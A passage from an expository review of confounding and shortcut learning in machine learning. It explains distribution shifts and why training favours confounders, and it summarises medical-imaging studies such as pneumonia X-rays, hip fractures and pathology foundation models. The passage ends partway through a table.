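Suppose a model learns to diagnose a disease from a sample in which half the patients are old, and a clinic then uses it on mostly old patients. If the disease is as common at each age as it was in training, the model should still work. Tan and colleagues call this a subpopulation shift, in which the sizes of the groups change but the inputs and outcomes within each group follow the same distribution as before.

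In the worked example, let c = 1 stand for old age, with ρ = 0.9 in training and equal numbers of young and old patients. In the clinic, 90% of patients are old, but the illness rates are still 90% among the old and 10% among the young. The model remains 90% accurate, and its probabilities are still correct. A model that used s alone would give patients with s = 1 a probability of illness of 0.80, when the true figure is now about 0.95, because it cannot account for illness having become more common.

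The model's probabilities stay correct only if the input reveals c clearly. If the trace of c is faint, the model's estimate of c depends partly on how common each value of c was in training. For example, a trace might indicate the right value of c 90% of the time, whichever value that is. Traces that indicate c = 1 are then right 90% of the time when both values are equally common, but only half the time when a tenth of patients have c = 1.

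Generalisation can also fail because the model has the wrong form. A model too simple to fit the true relation everywhere will fit best where the training cases were concentrated, and the new population may be concentrated elsewhere. This is why Rao and colleagues' synthetic experiment gave good results with the right mathematical form and poor ones with the wrong form. They consider some error in the model's form unavoidable in neuroimaging, where nobody knows the best model in advance.

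The most serious problem arises when c becomes more common and the outcome does not. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, describe a diagnostic model trained on mostly old patients and mostly young controls that doctors then use only for older people. If half of these older people are ill, the frequency of illness among the old has fallen from about 90% to 50%. The change in the frequency of c has changed its relation to y. In the worked example, c would now be 1 for everybody, and the model trained with ρ = 0.9 would classify everybody as ill and be right half the time.

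Here too the AUC can be reassuring. Since c has the same value for every patient, it raises everyone's odds by the same factor. Only s affects their ranking, so the AUC is 0.80. If c varies at random, it disturbs the ranking and the AUC is only 0.65. Clark and colleagues also found a smaller loss when the confounder was constant. When no test image had a watermark, their confounded networks scored 0.86, against 0.90 for networks trained without watermarks. That is a loss of four points, compared with ten on the images with randomly placed watermarks. In the worked example, a constant c causes no loss, so the networks may also have learned less about the animals themselves.

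### A change in how c relates to y

The break-even calculation describes this change, which is also the one researchers usually have in mind. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (2023) restricts the term "confounding shift" to it, defining the shift as a difference in P(y | c) between training and test data. Here, the term also covers a change in the distribution of c.

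Tan and colleagues describe two hospitals that use a model to search clinical notes for mentions of substance abuse. One hospital selects training notes that are likely to contain such mentions, so the model learns to treat that hospital's writing style as evidence of them. When the hospital later runs the model on its ordinary notes, where mentions are much rarer, the model overestimates substance abuse, even if nothing has changed at the other hospital.

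Rao and colleagues distinguish several patterns, which lead to very different accuracies in the worked example. A model trained with ρ = 0.9 is 50% accurate if the association is absent from the population of interest and 10% accurate if it is reversed. If the association has the same direction but is weaker, accuracy may be 70%, which is worse than using s alone, or 85%, which is better. If the association is present in the population but not in the training data (ρ = 0.5), the model ignores c and is 80% accurate. Using c would have given 90%, so the model misses an opportunity, but the alternative pathway does no harm.

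Experiments on this kind of change have to hold other quantities constant. Otherwise, a fall in accuracy might come from the outcome having become rarer. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) describes a method that resamples labelled texts to set the frequency of the outcome y among texts with c = 1 separately for training and testing, while keeping the overall frequencies of y and c the same.

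The size of the change also needs a measure. For two values of c and two outcomes, Tan and colleagues use

log α = log [P(y = 1 | c = 1) / P(y = 1 | c = 0)]

which is 0 when the outcome is equally frequent at both values of c. With ρ = 0.9, α is 9 and log α is about 2.2. With ρ = 0.1, it is about −2.2. The difference between its values in training and testing gives the size of the shift, so a complete reversal is twice as large as a disappearance. The 2023 paper on foundation models fits a line to a model's performance as α changes in the test data. A slope of zero means that the model is robust to this shift, although a model that always guesses at random would also have a slope of zero.

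### A change in how c appears in the input

The model can only infer c from its effect on X. For example, a network might learn to recognise 3 Tesla scans by their low noise. If a hospital then installs software that removes noise from all its scans, those from its 1.5 Tesla machine will look as if they came from the 3 Tesla one. The network will misidentify their field strength, even if the proportion of scans at each field strength and the relation between field strength and diagnosis haven't changed.

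Let r be the probability that the model reads c correctly, and suppose that its misreadings are unrelated to s and y. The value it reads then agrees with the outcome with probability

ρr + (1 − ρ)(1 − r)

With ρ = 0.9, the model's accuracy equals the break-even value of 0.8 when r = 0.875. If the model reads c correctly less than 87.5% of the time, it does worse than a rule based on s alone, even though c is still an excellent predictor. At r = 0.5 its accuracy is 50%, the same as if the association had vanished.

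Rao and colleagues assume that this change does not happen. Their method for correcting a biased sample requires that people with the same outcome and the same value of c have the same distribution of images in both populations. This is plausible for gender, which affects brains in much the same way wherever the scan takes place, but less so for scanners, because hospitals replace and update them. Such a change may also affect the real signal. Software that removes noise could make signs of disease clearer or erase them, and comparing accuracy before and after the installation would not separate the two effects.

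### When the association stays the same

If none of the three factors changes, the model trained with ρ = 0.9 remains 90% accurate in use, and removing c would lower its accuracy by ten percentage points. Rao and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts the severity of depression from brain images, in a sample where some people take a drug that affects the brain. If the drug treats depression successfully, people who take it may be less depressed, both in the sample and among future patients. The drug's trace in the images is then useful, and removing it could make predictions worse. If the drug affects the brain but does not treat depression, there is no reason to expect the association found in the sample to hold among future patients, and the trace is a confounder.

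A test set from the same source as the training data gives the same result in both situations. In the worked example, held-out accuracy is 90% whether ρ will be 0.9 or 0.1 in use. Cross-validation, in which each part of the sample takes a turn as the test set, has the same problem, so Rao and colleagues reject it for judging a model when a confounder may be present.

The test can favour the worse model. Clark and colleagues trained three sets of networks, and the confounded set had the highest AUC on images like its training images, at 0.92 against 0.89 and 0.90. The comparison was partly unfair because the watermark made the confounded task easier, but a developer who had only the confounded images would see only the 0.92.

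Measuring c in the training sample does not solve the problem either, because it gives the value of ρ only in that sample. We need to compare this with the value in the population of interest, which has to come from data on that population or from knowledge of how the association arose. Rao and colleagues add that imaging studies will almost certainly have unrecorded confounders, for which even the training-sample value is unknown.

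### Selection as a source of the association

Many associations between c and y arise from how a study selects its cases, which requires no change in the disease or the scanner. Suppose c and y are unrelated in the population, so that they agree for half of the people. A study recruits everyone for whom they agree and one in nine of those for whom they don't. Among the participants, c then agrees with y 90% of the time, as in the training sample of the worked example. In general, the odds of agreement among participants are the odds in the population multiplied by the ratio of the two recruitment rates.

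Ordinary recruitment can unintentionally have a similar effect. Chaibub Neto describes smartphone studies that attract both younger people and people with the disease, which makes enrolment a collider. This creates an association between age and disease only if illness multiplies the chance of joining by different amounts at different ages. If illness doubled everyone's chance of joining, the proportion of ill participants would be the same among young and old, and age would remain unrelated to disease. But if, for example, healthy young people join out of curiosity while healthy older people mostly stay away, most of the older participants will be ill and age will be associated with disease.

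Chaibub Neto and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in a Parkinson's study whose participants enrolled themselves and recorded their walking on a phone. Participants without the disease were usually younger than those with it. Two types of classifier reached AUCs above 0.81 on a test set with the same imbalance, but the researchers estimated that the AUCs would be only about 0.66 without the contribution of age and gender. These estimates describe how much the classifiers had learned about the disease itself, not how well they performed in a new population. Age is a real risk factor for Parkinson's, so in ordinary use a classifier might keep some of the advantage it gets from age.

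Gender is a clearer example of the risk in the same study. Parkinson's disease is more common in men, as Chaibub Neto notes, but women made up a larger share of the participants with the disease than of those without it. Recruitment seems to have reversed the association that holds in the population. A classifier that learned to treat a woman's gait as weak evidence for the disease would be right more often than not in the study but wrong in the general public.

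Researchers can also create the association by combining datasets collected for different purposes. Tan and colleagues describe a model that searches clinical notes for discussions of a patient's goals for end-of-life care. Its training data might combine notes from palliative care specialists, who have such discussions often, with notes from a random sample of emergency admissions. If the specialists later see every patient for routine screening, the discussions become rarer in their notes. If a unit for intensive care planning opens at the other source, the discussions become more frequent there. The model will then overestimate how often they occur in the specialists' notes and underestimate how often they occur in the other notes, and the two errors may partly cancel in the total.

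Grunenwald and colleagues simulated selection separately from their experiments with inserted markers. They selected training texts so that a chosen feature agreed with the label in 70% of one half of the data and 90% of the other, then tested the classifiers on texts in which it disagreed. Accuracy fell from 84% to 54% for book reviews, from 93% to 76% for news articles, and from 79% to 21% for film plots. How much accuracy falls evidently depends on the feature and the task as well as on the strength of the selection.

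An association that comes from selection may be harmless if the same selection continues when the model is in use. A hospital might train a model on patients referred by local doctors, then apply it to later referrals. As long as the doctors keep referring patients in the same way, the association will be present among the new patients. If the hospital instead uses the model to screen people without a referral, the association may disappear, even though the scanners, the disease and the model haven't changed.

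## Why does training take the pathway when a real signal is available?

In the worked example, training favours c because the real signal s is only 80% accurate. But a network can also rely on a confounder when the real signal would be enough by itself, as Geirhos and colleagues' network did when it classified stars and moons by their location.

### What the average loss rewards

Training strengthens any feature that lowers the average loss, whether or not it is relevant to the task. If a confounder agrees with the outcome in most training examples, relying on it lowers the loss on all of those examples.

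Once a model has learned c, training also pushes it less strongly to learn s. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The usual loss for classification is −log q, where q is the probability the model gives to the right answer. With this loss, each example pulls on the model's score with a strength of 1 − q, so examples that the model already predicts confidently from c do little to make it learn s.

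Suppose that s agrees with the outcome in all of 1,000 training examples and c in 900 of them. Before training, every q is 0.5, so each example pulls towards s with a strength of 0.5, for a total of 500. If the model learns c first and gives a probability of 0.9 to the answer c indicates, the 900 agreeing examples pull with a strength of 0.1 each and the other 100 with 0.9 each, for a total of 180. If c agrees in 990 examples and the model's confidence is 0.99, the total is about 20. If c agrees in all of them, the total approaches zero as the model becomes more confident.

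### Features that are easier to extract

The order in which a network learns features depends partly on how easily it can extract them. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks to separate handwritten digits below 5 from the rest, using red and green images whose colour partly predicted the answer. The networks learned the colour quickly and the digit became dominant only later, so a confounder that is learned first does not always remain dominant. Adding uninformative random noise to the images increased the reliance on colour, while using fewer examples for each update reduced it.

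*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the outcome (its predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it (its availability). Its experiments and theory indicate that a network can rely more on the less predictive of two features if that feature is more available. The theory predicts this bias for a network with one hidden layer of nonlinear units, but not for a linear network. The two properties are also related, as *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label increased.

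### Geometric skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that a model can rely on c even without these complications. They studied tasks in which the real signal fully determines the outcome, a linear rule can use that signal, and c is independent of the signal given the outcome. They traced the reliance on c to two kinds of imbalance in the training data, which they called geometric and statistical skews.

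To see how a geometric skew works, let y and c each be +1 or −1. The real signal s is now a number that always has the same sign as y, and its size indicates how clear the signal is. A linear classifier computes the score ws + vc and predicts its sign. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights, measured by w² + v², for which y × score is at least 1 on every training example. Gradient descent approaches this classifier, up to a scaling of the weights, if it runs long enough on data that a linear rule can separate.

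If s = y in every example, the examples in which c agrees with y require w + v ≥ 1, and those in which c disagrees require w − v ≥ 1. The smallest solution is w = 1 and v = 0, so the classifier ignores c even if c agrees with y in 99% of the examples.

In real data, some examples are harder than others. Suppose that the weakest signal has size 0.5 among the many examples in which c agrees, but size 2 among the few in which it disagrees. The requirements are then

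0.5w + v ≥ 1 and 2w − v ≥ 1

A classifier that uses s alone needs w = 2, so w² + v² = 4. But w = 0.8 and v = 0.6 also meet both requirements, with w² + v² = 1. The max-margin classifier therefore uses c. For a new case with a signal of size 0.5 and a disagreeing c, y × score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier gets it wrong, while one that uses s alone would get it right.

The disagreeing examples tend to be easier as a group because there are fewer of them. In experiments with images, Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier needed larger weights to separate a larger training set. They suspect that larger sets contain more of the rare, difficult cases, but they did not prove this. Their theorem takes the pattern as given. Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate the disagreeing examples by the real signal alone, divided by the size needed to separate all the examples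 that way. Then

1 − 2√r ≤ v ≤ 1/r − 1

In the example above, r is 0.25, so v must lie between 0 and 3. As c agrees with y more often, the disagreeing group shrinks and r falls towards 0. At r = 0.01, v is at least 0.8. Reversing c then reduces y × score by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify any example that had a margin of 1. When c is unrelated to y, r is close to 1 and v must be close to 0.

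### Statistical skew

A model can also rely on c because training stops before gradient descent has reached the max-margin classifier. Suppose s = y in every example and c = y in a fraction p of them. At the start, all examples have equal influence, so the average update is proportional to 1 for w and to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for v. With p = 0.9, v initially grows 80% as fast as w, even though the max-margin classifier sets v to 0.

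Nagarajan and colleagues analysed what follows under the loss e^(−y × score), which behaves much like the usual one. In this simple case, v stops growing when the pushes from the agreeing and disagreeing examples balance:

v = ½ log [p / (1 − p)]

This is about 1.1 for p = 0.9. w keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the training time, so halving the influence of c relative to s requires roughly squaring the training time. The model still classifies all its training examples correctly, but it will make mistakes on new cases where the real signal is weak enough and c indicates the opposite class.

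An experiment tested this effect in neural networks with two copies of each training image. An added feature agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. The agreeing copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication adds no harder examples, so it creates no geometric skew. Networks trained on the unequal set relied more on the added feature, for both handwritten digits and photographs.

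The theorems apply to linear classifiers. On these easy tasks, the two skews fully explain why such classifiers rely on c, since the classifiers do not rely on it when both skews are absent. Nagarajan and colleagues expect deep networks to also fail in other ways on more complicated tasks.

### When the confounder and the outcome never disagree

Under perfect confounding, c determines y in every training example. Suppose that s does too, and let f_s be the rule that uses s and f_c the rule that uses c. They give the same answer to every training example, so

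R_S(f_s) = R_S(f_c)

whatever the loss function. More examples from the same distribution would not separate them either. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, because the data are compatible with both rules and cannot establish which one the model should follow.

*Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (Xu, Zeng and Paisley, 2026) proves a version of this for models that predict sound from video. In its simulations, each "video" is a list of 32 numbers that encodes one of eight events and one of eight appearances. The sound depends on the event and its distance, not on the appearance. Under perfect confounding, enlarging the model from 2,700 to 1.1 million parameters did not reduce its error on test data in which appearance was unrelated to the event.

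Both rules fit the training data, so the result depends on which one training reaches more easily. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of the event signal while keeping appearance a perfect predictor in training. With the weakest signal, the mean squared error was 0.263 on the test data, compared with 0.001 on data like the training sample. With a signal 20 times as strong, the test error fell to 0.0027. So perfect confounding does not force a model to use c, though nothing in the training data prevents the model from doing so.

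Perfect confounding can also affect only part of a dataset. When four of the eight events were perfectly confounded, the error was 0.049 for those events and 0.0012 for the rest. Similarly, a medical dataset could have a moderate association between hospital and diagnosis overall, while every patient with one diagnosis came from the same hospital.

### Confounding strength and training time

Xu and colleagues also varied how strongly appearance and event were associated. In the table below, a strength of 0.95 means the simulation matched the appearance to the event 95% of the time and otherwise chose it at random. The values are mean squared errors on test data in which appearance and event were not associated.

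| Training steps | Strength 0.80 | Strength 0.90 | Strength 0.95 | Strength 0.99 | Strength 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.0033 | 0.0049 | 0.0099 | 0.0519 | 0.1046 |
| 1,500 | 0.0018 | 0.0021 | 0.0028 | 0.0216 | 0.1131 |
| 6,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.1320 |

At every strength below 1, longer training moved the model towards the causal solution. At 0.99 this took much longer, and the error after 400 steps was about 35 times as high as after 6,000. Appearance and event disagreed in just under 0.9% of the examples at that strength, rather than 1%, because random choice sometimes produces a match. With the study's usual batches of 256, that is about 900 disagreeing examples in 400 steps and 13,000 in 6,000.

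Under perfect confounding, the error rose modestly with longer training. The table has no error bars, so it is safer to conclude only that longer training did not help. The simulation deliberately made the event signal weaker than the appearance signal. The level at which confounding becomes severe will differ in real data, especially if the disagreeing examples are few and training reuses them.

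### Four levels of confounding in chest X-rays

In an earlier experiment with real images, confounding did serious damage even when it was well short of perfect. Garcia Santa Cruz, Husch and Hertel (2022), in *The effect of dataset confounding on predictions of deep neural networks for medical imaging*, combined chest X-rays of children from a hospital in Guangzhou with X-rays of adults from the United States. They trained networks to detect pneumonia while varying how often age group matched diagnosis. Each confounded dataset had two versions, one in which the patients with pneumonia were mostly children and the controls mostly adults, and one with the reverse.

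All the networks were tested on the same balanced set. The table gives the AUC separately for children and adults, with both versions where there are two.

| Confounding | Age group matches diagnosis | AUC, children | AUC, adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50% | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Light | 85% | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.75, 0.73 |
| Strong | 95% | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.68, 0.70 |
| Total | 100% | 0.81, 0.77 | 0.56, 0.54 |

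Age group is constant within each column and cannot directly affect the ranking, so the lower AUCs suggest that the networks had learned less about pneumonia itself. Under total confounding, they correctly classified at most 4% of the cases from any combination of age and diagnosis missing from training. Under light confounding, the AUC fell by only a few points, but the networks detected only 4% of adults with pneumonia when such patients were rare in the training data.

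The networks performed well throughout on data with the same confounding as the training sample, and three architectures gave nearly identical results. But age group coincided with image source, so the networks may have used differences between scanners or image processing instead of age. The experiment also does not show why the children's results were more robust. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues conjecture that a confounder is less likely to become a strong feature when the dataset is more homogeneous.

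### The effect of pretraining

Developers often fine-tune a network already trained on a large collection of other data, meaning they continue training it on their own examples. The earlier training affects which features are easy to extract. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared networks pretrained on ImageNet, which contains everyday photographs, with ones pretrained on RadImageNet, which contains medical images. They fine-tuned both to detect disease in chest X-rays and CT scans, adding confounders such as a small text tag to a chosen share of the positive images. For testing, they put the same confounder on the negative images instead.

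The two kinds of network performed about equally well on data like the training sample. On the reversed CT test, strengthening the association with the tag reduced the AUC from 0.84 to 0.02 after ImageNet pretraining, and to 0.22 after RadImageNet pretraining. An AUC below 0.5 means the network ranked most pairs of patients in the wrong order. When the confounder was noise-removal software, the AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.01 for ImageNet and from 0.83 to 0.60 for RadImageNet.

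Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that letters help to identify some objects in ImageNet, such as keyboards, so networks pretrained on it are already sensitive to text. But medical pretraining did not always help. Both kinds of network relied heavily on noise added to X-rays, which RadImageNet does not contain. When the researchers used patients' gender as the confounder, the gap between the two kinds of network was smaller, averaging 0.12. Networks without pretraining appeared robust on X-rays, but mainly because they tended to label every patient healthy. On the balanced CT data, they deteriorated about as much as the ImageNet networks.

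These were fairly small networks, fine-tuned on at most a few hundred images. Foundation models, which learn from very large datasets, can have the same problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) evaluated ten such models for microscope images of tissue and found that all of them strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later analysis of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues found that those with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), but none was fully robust.

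In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers built on these models use the encoded information. They kept six foundation models fixed and trained only the part that combines each model's outputs into a diagnosis. They raised the association between centre and diagnosis from none to perfect in the training data, while keeping the two unrelated in the test data. Accuracy generally fell as the association grew, but how much it fell depended on the foundation model.

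Pretraining on text as well as images did not reliably protect against the confounder. For breast cancer subtypes, the two models pretrained this way, CONCH and KEEP, remained accurate under strong confounding, while most of the others deteriorated substantially. But on a lymph node dataset, KEEP scored lowest of the six models with one of the two methods for combining the output. That score averages accuracy over all levels of confounding, so it may reflect a generally weak classifier as well as reliance on the centre.

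For language models, *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that pretraining can make an irrelevant trait especially easy to learn. Suppose that every solution in a set of mathematics examples happens to be sarcastic. The loss on a solution with task content T and trait S separates into two parts:

−log P(S, T) = −log P(T) − log P(S | T)

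A pretrained model may already be good at the mathematics, so the part for T is small. But it has learned that sarcasm is rare and unrelated to mathematics, so the part for S is large and pushes the model strongly towards sarcasm. This explanation assumes that the pretrained model treats the trait and the task as roughly independent. If it already predicted that they would occur together, the trait would be less surprising and fine-tuning would strengthen it less.

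## How much accuracy have confounded models lost in practice?

The harm from confounders is harder to measure in hospital data, where nobody planned them, than in the experiments described so far, where researchers created many of them deliberately. A study might report that a model did worse at a new hospital than at the one that supplied its training data, or worse among patients who resemble one another than among patients in general. Neither comparison measures the harm defined earlier, which is how much worse the model does than the best one the same developers could have trained without the confounder.

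### Pneumonia and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

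A network trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The hospital was the confounder. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set.

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of those from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, since these tokens often differ between hospitals. Removing the tokens would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suggest that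 hospitals may differ in how they take, process or compress their images, which would affect the whole image.

Pneumonia was more common at Mount Sinai partly because the patients were different. Most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai also used a looser standard for labelling than the other two sources. Its software read the radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia as present if a report mentioned it as a possibility. Knowing the hospital therefore helped predict both how ill a patient was likely to be and how readily an X-ray would be labelled positive. Zech and colleagues could not separate these contributions.

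### How much of the fall came from the hospital?

Adding data from a second hospital barely changed how well Zech and colleagues' network ranked patients within a hospital. When they tested the combined network on each training hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, compared with 0.802 and 0.750 for networks trained on that hospital alone. The difference between 0.931 and 0.815 is therefore not a good measure of the accuracy lost to the confounder.

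The 0.931 figure was high mainly because the test mixed patients from the two hospitals, so the network gained from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. Its performance within either hospital alone was lower.

In Indiana, the combined network did better than the networks trained only at NIH (0.725) or only at Mount Sinai (0.756). Indiana had just 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so these differences could be due to chance, but they give no sign that combining the data made the network worse. The clearest harm was to the developers' estimate of how well their network performed.

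Zech and colleagues then ran an experiment that comes closer to measuring the harm. They selected five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% while changing how the cases were divided between the hospitals. We can calculate how well the hospital alone would predict pneumonia in each set. If a yes-or-no variable is present in a fraction a of the cases with the outcome and a fraction b of those without it, ranking by that variable gives

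AUC = ½ + ½(a − b)

When the pneumonia rate is 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, for example, 99% of patients with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai, compared with only 47% of patients without it. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone then gives an AUC of 0.76.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC from the hospital alone (calculated) | Network's AUC, same two hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
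|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The Indiana column shows how networks trained with and without the association scored on the same external patients. The networks trained on unequal rates scored 0.03 to 0.09 lower on these patients than the balanced network. On test sets with the same imbalance as their training data, they scored 0.07 to 0.16 higher than the balanced network did on its own test set. A developer without the Indiana data would have concluded that the most confounded network was the best.

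The size of this harm is uncertain. In Indiana, the 95% confidence intervals for the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819) and the worst network (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. The study tested for significant differences between each network's internal and external results, but not between the networks' Indiana results. All four networks trained on unequal rates did worse than the balanced one, which suggests a real effect, but all five figures depend on the same 39 X-rays with pneumonia.

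Building a separate model for each hospital might not avoid the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell whether a portable X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they reviewed the images by hand.

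### Hip fractures among similar patients

Some of the same researchers used a different test on a model for hip fractures. *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018) used over 23,000 hip X-rays, about 3% of which showed a fracture. A network already trained on everyday photographs converted each X-ray into 2,048 numbers, and a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) fitted to those numbers detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78.

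Badgeley and colleagues also used the same numbers to predict 5 facts about the patient, such as age and whether the patient had recently fallen, and 14 "hospital process" variables, such as which scanner took the image. All 19 predictions were better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner's model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the request as a priority. Fifteen of the 19 variables were also associated with fracture across the whole dataset, so they were potential confounders.

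Hospital process variables predicted fractures better than the image did. They gave an AUC of 0.89 without any X-ray, and adding the image features did not improve that AUC. A likely reason is that these variables reflect what doctors already suspected. For example, someone who arrives by ambulance after a fall may get an urgent X-ray on the emergency department's scanner, while someone with long-standing hip pain gets a routine appointment elsewhere.

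To find out how much the image model depended on these variables, Badgeley and colleagues changed the test set but not the model. They kept all 207 test images with fractures and chose a similar number of images without fractures as controls. In one version they chose the controls at random. In the others they matched the controls to the fracture cases by choosing patients without fractures who were as similar as possible on certain variables.

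| Variables used for matching | AUC | Fractures detected | Controls wrongly classified as fractures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 155 of 207 | 49 of 209 |
| Age and gender | 0.76 | 161 of 207 | 68 of 198 |
| All patient variables | 0.67 | 155 of 207 | 95 of 209 |
| Patient and hospital process variables | 0.52 | 153 of 207 | 128 of 204 |

With full matching, the model was no better than guessing. Its AUC was 0.52 according to the paper's text and 0.53 according to a table, and both are compatible with 0.5. The model still detected about three quarters of the fractures, because the fracture images were the same throughout. But it gave a false alarm for 63% of the controls, up from 23% with random controls. It seems to have learned what kind of patient has a fracture, and in which circumstances, but little about what broken bone looks like.

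Matching on age and gender alone hardly changed the AUC, so a researcher who had recorded only those two variables might have wrongly concluded that the model was not confounded.

The model's AUC might stay near 0.78 in a new hospital that sent its patients to scanners in the same way, rather than fall to 0.52. The matched figure of 0.52 is more relevant to a radiologist who wants help with patients whom a doctor already suspects of having a fracture. Those patients are similar on the variables the model uses, so it could contribute very little.

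Badgeley and colleagues repeated the experiment on another hip fracture model, which William Gale and colleagues had developed with data from Adelaide, and its AUC was 0.99 both with and without full matching. The test was less thorough because the Adelaide dataset had fewer recorded variables, but an AUC of 0.99 is difficult to reach through a confounder alone. By the formula above, a yes-or-no variable would have to be present in almost every patient with a fracture and almost nobody else.

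The contrast suggests that X-rays contain a strong enough signal for this task and that Badgeley and colleagues' model failed to extract it. Their network had learned its features from everyday photographs, and they did not retrain it on X-rays. As in the earlier worked example, a weaker real signal makes the confounder more useful for prediction.

Badgeley and colleagues also considered a problem that arises even when the associations stay the same. A doctor who knows that a patient has fallen may combine that knowledge with the model's prediction, unaware that the prediction already reflects it. Suppose a recent fall triples the odds of a fracture. If the model has inferred the fall from the image, the doctor will triple the odds a second time and overestimate the risk.

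The researchers simulated this doctor with a calculation that treated the model's prediction and the patient's records as independent evidence. This calculation had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image features and patient variables together, and 0.79 for the patient variables alone. By this measure, the double counting reduced performance only slightly, and the image model was still of some use. But the AUC may not reflect the overestimated risks.

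### Predicting mutations from tumour images

The confounders in the X-ray studies came largely from how hospitals work. Recent cancer studies have found similar losses in accuracy where the confounder is part of the tumour itself.

Pathologists diagnose cancer by looking at thin, stained slices of tumour under a microscope. The choice of treatment may depend on biomarkers, such as mutations in particular genes, which usually require a separate laboratory test. Developers have therefore trained models to predict biomarkers from images of the slices. A March 2026 press release from the University of Warwick, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, describes a study of these models by Muhammad Dawood and colleagues in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. They analysed more than 8,000 samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer.

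Mutations in the BRAF gene often occur in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), an accumulation of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. A model can learn to recognise the appearance of tumours with MSI and predict a BRAF mutation in all of them. Its predictions become unreliable for tumours that have MSI without the mutation, or the mutation without MSI.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of tumours with a BRAF mutation have MSI, compared with 10% of those without the mutation. A model that detects MSI perfectly, and nothing else, would predict BRAF mutations with an AUC of 0.85. But if doctors used it only on tumours with MSI, every tumour would get the same score and the AUC would be 0.5.

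Dawood and colleagues tested for this by stratification, measuring accuracy separately in groups of patients who share a value of the suspected confounder. Accuracy fell substantially in groups such as high-grade breast cancers and tumours with MSI. Grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks, may itself be a legitimate signal for some purposes.

For certain tasks, the models were just over 80% accurate, while a much simpler predictor that used only grade was about 75% accurate. Pathologists already assess grade, so a hospital that adopted such a model would gain about five percentage points over what it could predict from its existing records. That is much less than the thirty points by which 80% accuracy beats guessing when the outcome is evenly balanced.

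### Five foundation models and 1,038 breast cancers

In *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?*, Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026) measured losses within subgroups of breast cancer, using potential confounders that Dawood and colleagues identified. Their data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour images and molecular measurements. They kept five foundation models for tissue images fixed and trained a simple classifier on each model's output to predict a biomarker.

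The biomarkers in the table are mutations in two genes, CDH1 and TP53, and the presence of the progesterone receptor, a protein that responds to a hormone. The potential confounders are the presence of the oestrogen receptor, which is listed twice, and histological type, which describes how the cancer cells are arranged. Each range covers the five foundation models.

| Biomarker | Potential confounder | Subgroup with the largest drop | AUC, all breast cancers | AUC, subgroup | Drop in AUC |
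|---|---|---|---|---|---|
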